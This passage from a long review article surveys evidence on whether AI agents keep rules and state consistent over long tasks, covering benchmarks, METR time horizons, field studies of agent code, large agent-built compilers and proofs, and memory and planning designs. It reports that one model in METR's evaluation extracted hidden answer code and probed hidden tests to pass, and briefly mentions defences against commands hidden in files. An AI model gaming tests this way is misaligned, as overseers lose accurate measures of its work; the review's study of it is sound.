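Independent errors would not produce such a fall, because four tasks in a row, each with a 92.6% chance of success, would all succeed 74% of the time. But the model got no feedback during the robot tasks. It wrote a complete plan in advance and the simulator carried it out, so the model could not notice a dropped cube and pick it up again. These figures therefore measure planning without feedback more than keeping track of a changing system.

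The choice of starting tasks may exaggerate the decline on websites and operating systems. The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and some of those successes were probably luck.

HORIZON grades the outcome of a run, which can depend on the agent's reply as well as the final state. In one failed web run, the agent cancelled an order and confirmed the cancellation, but answered with a sentence instead of the single word "Canceled".

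### Lost state, bad plans and forgotten instructions

Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model label the failed runs using seven categories, which fall into four groups for studying invariants.

| Kind of failure | HORIZON categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or wrong state | Environment, history error accumulation, memory limitation | A first query forgets to exclude deleted records, and every later query reuses its inflated result |
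| Unchecked assumption | False assumption | The agent takes "126 records found" on a product report to be the number of reviews |
| Bad plan | Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer has finished |
| Misread or forgotten instruction | Instruction, catastrophic forgetting | Told never to touch the payments tables, the agent later proposes deleting an index on them |

In HORIZON's examples, "catastrophic forgetting" mostly means overlooking an instruction that is still in the context window, whereas the term usually means that a network loses old skills when it learns new ones.

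The inflated query result is the closest match to the web shop's five missing units, because the answer can be wrong even if every later step is correct. In a simpler case of lost state, an agent had to add a laundry detergent to a wish list and look up the latest cancelled order. It did both, then decided it still needed to add a detergent and started searching again.

The published totals make it hard to tell how common lost state is. The paper attributes 72.5% of failures to "process-level" risks, a group that combines planning errors and misread instructions with two kinds of lost state. It attributes the other 27.5% to "design-level" risks, which combine memory limits with false assumptions and forgotten instructions.

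Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks and that stronger models alone are unlikely to remove them. The first claim relies on a model's labels, which are plausible but rough. The model's agreement with one human annotator on 40 runs was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement between two human annotators was only 0.61. The second claim is a prediction, because the experiment did not compare successive generations of models.

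### Running a shop for a year

Simulated businesses run for much longer. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a merchant account on a simulated Chinese marketplace for one year. The agent bargains with suppliers, buys stock, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. It also has to withdraw its revenue before the next operating charge is due. A year of tool calls fills the context window many times over, and the harness discards the oldest turns first, so by November the agent's context may no longer include what it bought in March.

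The main score is the money left at the end of the year, which measures the final state. Six other scores cover how the agent ran the business, including its cash flow and solvency. Solvency is the closest of these to an invariant, because a shop has to be able to pay its bills throughout the year.

*StoreBench* (2026) has agents run a shop for 365 days, with twelve operations a day, while orders, returns and fines keep arriving. The benchmark scores each run, and a reference point called the smart-triage anchor scores 0.764.

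| Model | Full-year score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.496 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.783 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.862 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.966 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.974 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.976 |

A full year allows 4,380 operations, so the leading agents can keep a routine business going for a long time. All the models except Gemini scored higher on the full year than on StoreBench's short tasks. However, the full year had no scripted shocks, and the agents used a different harness with extended thinking, so the higher scores do not show that longer tasks are easier.

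Gemini's low average comes mostly from one unchecked assumption. In four of nine attempts, it stated that a background process was running the shop, then waited instead of acting. Those four attempts averaged about 0.1, while the other five averaged 0.799. Checking the unshipped orders should have exposed the mistake.

High scores in such simulations are weak evidence that agents maintain invariants. The simulator keeps the accounts, so an agent can misjudge the stock but cannot corrupt the count the way the faulty cancel function does. A business can also survive mistakes. An agent that got 1% of its operations wrong would make about 44 errors in a year, but an error such as a late parcel can lead to a fine without affecting anything else.

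Agents do worse when the business needs a good strategy. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents managed a fictional company for 500 days, setting prices, marketing and budgets from noisy data. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished their best runs with more than the $1 million they started with, but every model ended with less cash than a simple rule-based program. Because CEO-Bench compares cash on hand, an agent could do badly through poor forecasts even if it never lost track of the company's state.

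### A written policy as the invariant

Customer-service benchmarks are closer to the web shop's rules, because the agent changes records while following a written policy. The best known are τ-bench ("tau-bench") and its successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench. τ²-bench covers airline, retail and telecom support (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). In some tasks the agent has to refuse a request that the policy forbids, while in others it has to make the correct change. Some telecom tasks also need steps that only the customer can take, so the agent has to guide a process it does not fully control.

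*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses 50 of the airline cases, gives the exact scoring rule:

reward = [final database = target database] × [customer told every required fact].

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Software produces the target by running the correct actions on a fresh copy of the database. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its judgment does not affect the score.

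The score therefore covers the final state and part of the conversation, but no intermediate state. Suppose the web shop's policy requires an agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling an order. An agent that cancels first and asks afterwards leaves the same database as one that follows the policy, and both get full marks. If an agent issues a refund that the policy forbids, the records change and the agent loses the point.

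τ-bench can detect a broken constraint only if the violation affects the final database or whether the customer is told the required facts, though *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers it well suited to measuring whether agents respect constraints. *CXBench* (2026) addresses this limitation by grading the process separately from the outcome. It also cites earlier results from SOPBench in which agents reached correct outcomes by incorrect procedures.

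Checking whole conversations has its own difficulties. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) audited 1,980 old τ-bench runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for policy violations. The researchers had to correct their first labels, which matched some actions to the wrong results because most of the logs reused identification numbers. A rule about spending was also a poor test. Only 22 of the 221 runs that followed it included a completed charge or refund, so an auditor could do well just by noticing whether any money had moved.

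Even a perfect audit of these runs would not show how mistakes build up, because the scoring starts each case from a fresh database and a wrong booking never affects the next customer. In this respect, the τ-bench family resembles single-patch coding benchmarks more than chained ones.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely quoted measure of how well AI agents perform on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Task length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the agent spends working. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them.

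METR fits a curve to each model's results, which gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b · ln t))).

Here a reflects the model's overall ability, and b reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the time at which P(t) = 0.5, which is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter, at e^((a − ln 4)/b).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
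|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the times humans need for them are more often guesses. METR calls measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

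Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with new tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates.

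The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizon values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

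### Why a long horizon is not enough

A long horizon is good evidence against the view that agents consider only the next step. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task.

A 50% success rate is far too low for a rule that must always hold. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. If failures were equally likely in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. The real figure could be quite different, because failures depend heavily on the task. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

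The tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success. An agent that breaks an unwritten convention loses points only if the scoring software checks for it. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

A model can get a passing score while breaking the rules. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model sometimes extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, or submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. Counting these runs as failures gives the table's estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

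*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated using METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. By Faisal's account, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The exact ratios mean little, because Naam had to derive the METR-style values from other benchmark scores and real tasks differ from METR's in many ways. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

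### Which failures shrink

METR's results give the clearest comparison between older and newer models. GPT-5 failed about half of the tasks that take an expert a little over two hours, and within a year several models succeeded about as often on tasks several times as long. Failures on long, well-specified tasks are therefore quickly becoming less common, which fits the view that they come largely from errors that better models make less often.

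Models have improved more slowly at work that needs judgment. In one of METR's new tasks, models design evaluations for METR's own researchers. A year ago every model was "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", but according to Faisal, METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use.

Rule-breaking has not declined steadily as models have become more capable. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, though it cautions that how prompts and instructions are worded can affect the rate. Recent models also still make assumptions without checking them, as Gemini's idle shop shows. HORIZON tested two models from 2025, so the much better results on StoreBench might reflect stronger models, but the tasks are too different to tell.

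## What happens in real projects and large finished works

Three studies from 2026 looked for damage in real projects where people use agents and found less than the chained coding benchmarks would suggest. In these projects, people decide which work to give an agent and can reject the result, whereas benchmark designers choose the tasks and decide what counts as a failure.

### Rules in agents' instruction files

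Coding agents start each session with no memory of the project, so many developers keep an instruction file for them, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, searched these files in 3,346 open-source projects for dependency rules like the web shop's database rule. A language model picked out the rules and translated them into a form a program can check, and Ghimire reviewed every translation. An ordinary program then compared the resulting 184 rules with the import lines in the code.

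The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of these cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. One rule banned imports of the MUI library because "we are actively removing it". The code had 132 such imports when the rule appeared and 74 at the end of the study. Another rule banned a library from business code that imported it 107 times, and that number never fell. Such a rule is a goal rather than an invariant, because the code broke it from the start. It also gives an agent conflicting cues, because the code around its next edit contradicts its instructions.

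Ghimire and Damian checked whether agents break rules more often than people do by examining 7,480 later commits (saved sets of changes) to code covered by a rule. They counted a commit as agent-assisted if it carried a visible trace of an agent, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author.

| | Commits | Commits that broke a rule | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | 1,728 | 5 | 0.29% |
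| Other | 5,752 | 9 | 0.16% |

The agent-assisted rate is 1.8 times as high, but 14 breaks are too few to establish a real difference. When the researchers compared commits within the same projects, the odds of a break were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 10.2. They estimate that reliably detecting a difference this large would take about 54,000 commits. Some agents leave no trace, so the other group probably includes agent work too, which would make any difference look smaller.

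Even rare breaks become likely over enough commits. The horizon formula gives a project a 50% chance of a new break within about 239 commits at the higher rate and about 433 at the lower one. The program checked only direct imports, so it would not detect a breach of the shop's billing rule.

### Architecture after agents arrive

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, used Arcan, a program that maps a project's dependencies, to look for four kinds of architectural flaw. By far the most common is the cyclic dependency, in which a chain of imports leads from one part of the program back to itself, so whether one exists depends on the whole chain.

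Larsen and Moghaddam followed 151 established open-source Java projects for 13 months each. Of these, 74 began using agents halfway through, and the other 77 were similar projects with no sign of agent use. They compared the changes in the two groups over the same months to remove trends that affected both.

Relative to the comparison projects, the adopters' code grew by 12.8%, while their number of flaws rose by 1.1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. The 95% interval for the change in flaws runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so moderate harm remains possible. Flaws per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but only because the amount of code grew.

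The result covers only the first six months after adoption, in projects whose architecture already existed. Arcan also ran out of memory on some of the largest projects, where agents might have the most trouble. It doesn't check code against the architecture the developers intended, so it could miss a change that breaks the web shop's billing rule without creating a cycle.

Larsen and Moghaddam contrast their result with an earlier study by Hao He and other researchers, which found that code complexity rose by 41% across 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool. One untested explanation for the difference is that agents write more complicated code inside modules but respect the boundaries between them.

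### Twice the output at one company

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

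| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, but the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-authored change.

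He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They warn that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Nobody would revert the web shop's faulty cancel button, for example, because it appears to work. Weeks later, someone might notice that the stock count is off and write a correction, which would count as one more bug fix. The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, but the data do not show whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

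Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, which usually have more unwritten rules that a change can break. The 12% increase could be due to chance.

### Why the damage looks smaller than in benchmarks

In BOBA-Bench, agents caused a new failure in 9% of requests, about 30 times the rate at which agent-assisted commits broke a rule in Ghimire and Damian's study. Much of that gap is probably because BOBA-Bench counted broken behaviour, whereas the observational studies counted forbidden imports, structural flaws and reverts. Dente and colleagues' agents also mostly kept the structural rules while their programs behaved incorrectly, so a low rate of broken rules can occur alongside a much higher rate of broken behaviour.

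Real projects also check what agents write. The agent can usually read and run the existing tests, which BOBA-Bench hides, and some of the projects that Ghimire and Damian studied enforce their import rules with automatic checks. A fault caught this way may never enter the project's history, where researchers would find it.

Human review also catches some errors but misses others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to review. But reverts did not rise as human review became rarer, so review cannot be the whole explanation.

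Studies of open-source projects differ on how often people review pull requests involving AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in a large set of AI-related projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without any explicit review.

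Many real changes are too simple to do much damage. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 945 build files, which tell software how to assemble a program, before and after agents edited them. In 824 of them, an automatic checker found no flaws before or after, and a manual analysis suggested that most edits were simple, such as updating a version number. Agents introduced flaws in 66 files and removed old ones in 31. Few of BOBA-Bench's requests are probably this simple.

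The choice of projects matters too. Larsen and Moghaddam studied mature projects, Ghimire and Damian studied projects whose developers were careful enough to write down their rules, and the company in the third study had unlimited budgets for AI tools. Developers can also keep the riskiest work for themselves. None of the three studies can separate these explanations, and the benchmarks differ from real projects in all of these ways at once.

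### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Large finished works are another kind of evidence. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and its parts have to agree on many details, such as how much memory each kind of data uses and how one function passes values to another. If two parts disagree, the compiled program may crash far from the mistake.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. The agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing.

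The compiler took two weeks to build, according to the news report *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*. Each agent worked in its own copy of a shared code repository and claimed tasks to divide the work. InfoQ (2026) reports that the sessions ran without human intervention.

Carlini's contribution came earlier, when he had to design the harness, including the tests and feedback that let the agents work without him, according to *Link* (2026), a blogger's summary of the project. The resulting compiler could also handle large database programs such as SQLite and Postgres, but it had limitations he couldn't fix. *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, a reader's notes under the same title as Carlini's post, states that success requires the software that verifies the agents' work to be nearly perfect.

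Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. But compilers are an unusually favourable case, because programmers have written many of them, their overall design is well known, and existing C programs provide a huge supply of tests. A team of agents building a new kind of product would have none of these advantages.

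### Proofs that software can check

A mathematical proof is also a system whose parts must fit, because one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with code in Lean, a language for proofs that software can check step by step. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

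On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant of an n × n table grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The conjecture says the permanent has no such limit.

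The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds that the two proofs establish. Anthropic's shows that the permanent needs at least

exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for some constant c > 0 once n is large enough, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since n^k = exp(k · log n), both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude discovered the argument for Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced a Lean version with about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. OpenAI's proof also has a Lean version.

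Lean makes this kind of consistency easier to maintain. Once it has accepted a theorem, an agent can rely on the theorem's statement without rereading its proof. The global question of whether the argument holds becomes a long series of local checks, as with the labelled modules in the web shop. But somebody still has to choose intermediate theorems that together lead to the goal, and Lean can't check whether the final statement means what its readers think it means.

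### When agents lost track of a proof

Agents can fail at a large formal proof even when Lean checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents translated a known proof of the theorem into Lean. The result has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. In the first attempts, the agents made some early progress but "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively.

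The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. It stores statements separately from proofs so that Lean runs faster. It also describes each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. With this platform and a new harness, the agents finished in 11 days.

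Lean checked the finished proof, and another program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in the standard library. The agents followed a published version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so the mathematical ideas came from people. The researcher Tianyi Peng gave only occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

People also supplied a central idea for another large proof. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". The agents used an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, according to Scientific American. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians and that Lean confirmed the result. The run took about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars, according to The Next Web.

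### Which part deserves the credit

These works refute the claim that systems built on language models cannot keep a large body of work consistent. They are much weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the consistency could come from the model's ability to reason about the whole, the checker that rejected bad steps, the shared repository or graph, or the large number of attempts. Companies have little reason to announce failed runs, so the successes do not show how often these systems work.

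The Fermat project comes closest to separating these causes, because its agents had Lean both before and after the change that made the project succeed. A checker alone was evidently not enough for them. But the move to Prove2Me changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the graph, the faster checking or the searchable descriptions led to the success. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the project, removing one of these at a time.

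All of these projects also had a goal that software could test. Ordinary programs often lack such a goal, even for simple rules. Ghimire and Damian found a dependency rule in 357 sentences, but only 176 of those sentences were precise enough to check against the code.

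## Adding memory and planning: proposals and trials

Unlike the Fermat project, a controlled trial adds one component and changes nothing else. The versions it compares should use the same model, tools and tasks, and roughly the same number of tokens, because a component that runs the model ten times as often might help only because of the extra runs. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 coding agents, points out that earlier work compared agents running on different models, so nobody could tell whether the harness or the model made the difference.

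Memory components determine what text the model receives at each turn, and planning components determine how the agent chooses its next action. Some harnesses also divide a task and give each piece to a separate run of the model.

### Four kinds of memory

| Design | What the harness does | Why the stock rule may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Running transcript | Adds the latest action and its result to the full history at each turn | The history outgrows the context window |
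| Summary | Replaces old history with a shorter account when the text gets too long | The summary leaves it out |
| Structured state | Fetches entries from a store outside the model at each turn, then saves new results there | Nobody stored it, or the search does not return it |
| Instruction file | Gives the model the same project notes in every session | The file does not mention it |

Rombaut found seven methods of shortening long transcripts among the 13 agents. Summarizing is the most common general approach, according to *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), but it assumes an agent can safely forget some early details. That assumption fits invariants poorly. The stock rule, for example, may not matter for fifty turns, until the correctness of the cancel function depends on it.

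In *Structured Cognition for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents*, Kim (2025) proposes keeping the state outside the model. In this design, called the Structured Cognitive Loop, the model does only the reasoning, and other software handles memory and control.

1. Software retrieves relevant information from the store.
2. The model proposes what to do.
3. A controller compares the proposal with the goal and constraints, and decides whether to continue, revise or stop.
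4. Software carries out the action.
5. Software saves the result in the store.

In one test task, the agent must choose San Francisco if it is above 77°F, otherwise Miami if it is above 82°F, and otherwise New York. If San Francisco is at 74°F and Miami at 84°F, the answer is Miami. Kim describes how an agent with only a transcript might check Miami twice, lose track of the 84°F reading and choose New York.

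Over 360 episodes of three such tasks, the loop succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 70% to 77% for the ordinary agents. All the agents used the same base model and tools, and the external memory and the controller each contributed to the gain. But the tasks take only a few steps, and Kim calls the results preliminary. They are weak evidence of whether a current model would keep a rule better over hundreds of changes. Sapunov's agents, however, also found more constraints when their maps stayed in context.

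Agents can retrieve from a knowledge base only what someone has recorded there. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a knowledge base that agents searched while working on a large game. When the developer wanted to change the equipment system, a search found no documentation for the related item-drop system because nobody had written any. Writing it took one session, and agents could then look it up in later work. This evidence comes from case studies of a single project, with no comparison group.

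### Trials of instruction files

Researchers have tested instruction files more than any other memory design. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) measured whether the files help agents fix bugs and add features. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and token use but not correctness. The table compares agents that had the developers' own file with agents that had none.

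| Trial | Tasks | Models | Change in success | Change in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | 138 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini, Qwen3-30B-Coder | +2.4% on average | More steps, higher cost |
| Khatri | 17 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 | +2.3 and −1.9 points | Little change |
| Lulla and colleagues | 124 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Not measured | Median time down 29% |

All the changes in success could be due to chance. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested files written by language models. These files raised costs by 20% or more and lowered success slightly, though that drop could also be due to chance.

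Khatri read the near misses, in which an agent failed only one to four tests, and found mistakes in implementation rather than missing knowledge. One task required the program to refresh a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. But Khatri's trial is too small to rule out a useful effect. He estimated that it would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

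The trials produced conflicting results on effort, perhaps because the tasks differed. Lulla and colleagues limited their tasks to changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files, and chose instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions. In the trial by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents with an instruction file ran more tests and read more of the code.

Agents do appear to act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. A file can therefore get agents to follow a rule without raising their success rate, because the tests may not check that rule.

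Trials that measure architecture directly have had more favourable results. In *Improving LLM-assisted code generation through the use of architectural documents*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai (2026) gave one agent a description of the intended architecture in three experiments with human oversight. The code matched the architecture substantially better with the description. Having the model also write an implementation plan further improved the program's function and modularity.

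Part of a file's effect may have nothing to do with its content. Zhang et al. (2026) ran coding agents more than 5,000 times with different sets of rules. On tasks selected to reveal differences, random rules raised success by 13.8 points, exactly as much as rules chosen by experts. Every rule that helped by itself was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and every rule that hurt was a positive instruction. Random rules contain no special knowledge of a project, so they must help in some other way, perhaps by making the agent more cautious.

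The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, notes that OpenAI's Codex cuts off combined instructions beyond 32 KiB by default. A rule at the end of a very long instruction file may therefore never reach the model. The foundation also stresses that the file offers guidance and cannot enforce anything.

### When the file is out of date

An instruction file can preserve a rule that the code no longer follows. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of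 its 80 runs, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu attribute this to training models to rank instructions above text they read through tools, which protects them from commands hidden in files and web pages. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Adding one sentence giving existing code precedence to the user's own instructions raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

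The same sentence could do harm when the rule is right and the code is wrong. In Ghimire and Damian's study, for example, developers were still removing the banned library. An agent cannot tell from the conflict alone whether the rule or the code is out of date.

### How the best-looking first step can lose

Wang and colleagues write their greedy policy, the model of step-by-step reasoning in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, as a formula. In state s, the agent takes the action

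π(s) = argmax over a of r̂(s, a, T(s, a)),

where T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, and r̂ is a score for that one step. Nothing that happens later affects the choice.

Suppose an agent in the web shop has to cancel an order for 5 units without breaking the stock rule. Only the order's record shows how many units it contained. The agent's options might look like this, with invented scores out of 10.

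| First action | Immediate score | Best final result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the order | 8 | 0, because the agent no longer knows how many units to restock |
| Read the quantity | 3 | 10, because the agent can restock 5 units and then delete the order |

A greedy agent deletes the order. An agent that compares the final results reads the quantity first.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for any step-by-step score that ranks one action above another, they can construct a world in which the greedy agent ends with nothing and the best path yields an arbitrarily large reward. Beam search, which keeps several promising paths at once, has the same weakness because the right first step may rank too low to be kept. In some of these worlds, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

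These are worst cases. The greedy choice would be correct if the score already reflected long-term consequences, and training might give a model such a score for the situations it usually encounters. A short lookahead also fails if the bad result occurs after the simulation ends.

### Looking ahead with FLARE

FLARE, the planning method that Wang and colleagues propose, adds a search to each decision.

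1. The model proposes a small set of possible actions.
2. FLARE simulates what would follow from them, by default to a depth of three steps.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each path as a whole.
4. FLARE passes the score back to every action on the path, so a bad ending lowers the value of the first step.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest value, then plans again from the new state.

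During the simulations, FLARE chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)).

Q combines the results of earlier simulations that included the action, N counts visits to a state or action, and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that FLARE has seldom tried.

Most of the tests used knowledge graphs, networks of facts in which an agent answers a question by following links. Every graph contained a path to the answer. The table shows accuracy on CWQ, the hardest of three benchmarks, with two existing harnesses.

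| Model | Think-on-Graph, step by step | Think-on-Graph with FLARE | Plan-on-Graph, step by step | Plan-on-Graph with FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 46.9% | 58.1% | 65.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama 70B | 50.5% | 63.2% | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.9% | 69.9% | 66.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 73.6% | 68.6% | 78.8% |

Wang and colleagues also built traps, which were first steps that looked best but led nowhere useful. Step-by-step agents took the trap 55.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% for agents with FLARE. All the strategies performed equally well when every agent had to take the correct first step. This is good evidence that the first choice caused much of the poor performance. Larger token budgets barely helped the step-by-step agents, so extra computation alone does not explain FLARE's gains.

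The evidence that agents need an explicit planner is weaker. None of the four models in the table is a reasoning model. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FLARE raised success from 61.3% to 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. Wang and colleagues say such a model has partial lookahead, but its result suggests that training can provide most of the planner's benefit.

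FLARE also depends on a way to simulate actions and judge the results. If the language model that scores the paths does not account for stock, it will score a cancellation without restocking as a success. The first visible harm, such as a false warning about low stock, may come long after the third simulated step. A stated invariant reduces how far the agent has to look ahead, because the sum is 95 immediately after the cancellation.

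### Separate roles for separate jobs

Microsoft's Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) divides planning among several copies of a language model, each with its own prompt. In *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Easterbrook and Momennejad describe the finding that led to this design, which is that models can often perform the parts of planning separately but have trouble coordinating them. In MAP, an Actor proposes actions and a Monitor rejects invalid ones. A Predictor and an Evaluator then search through possible futures, and an Orchestrator decides when the system has reached its goal.

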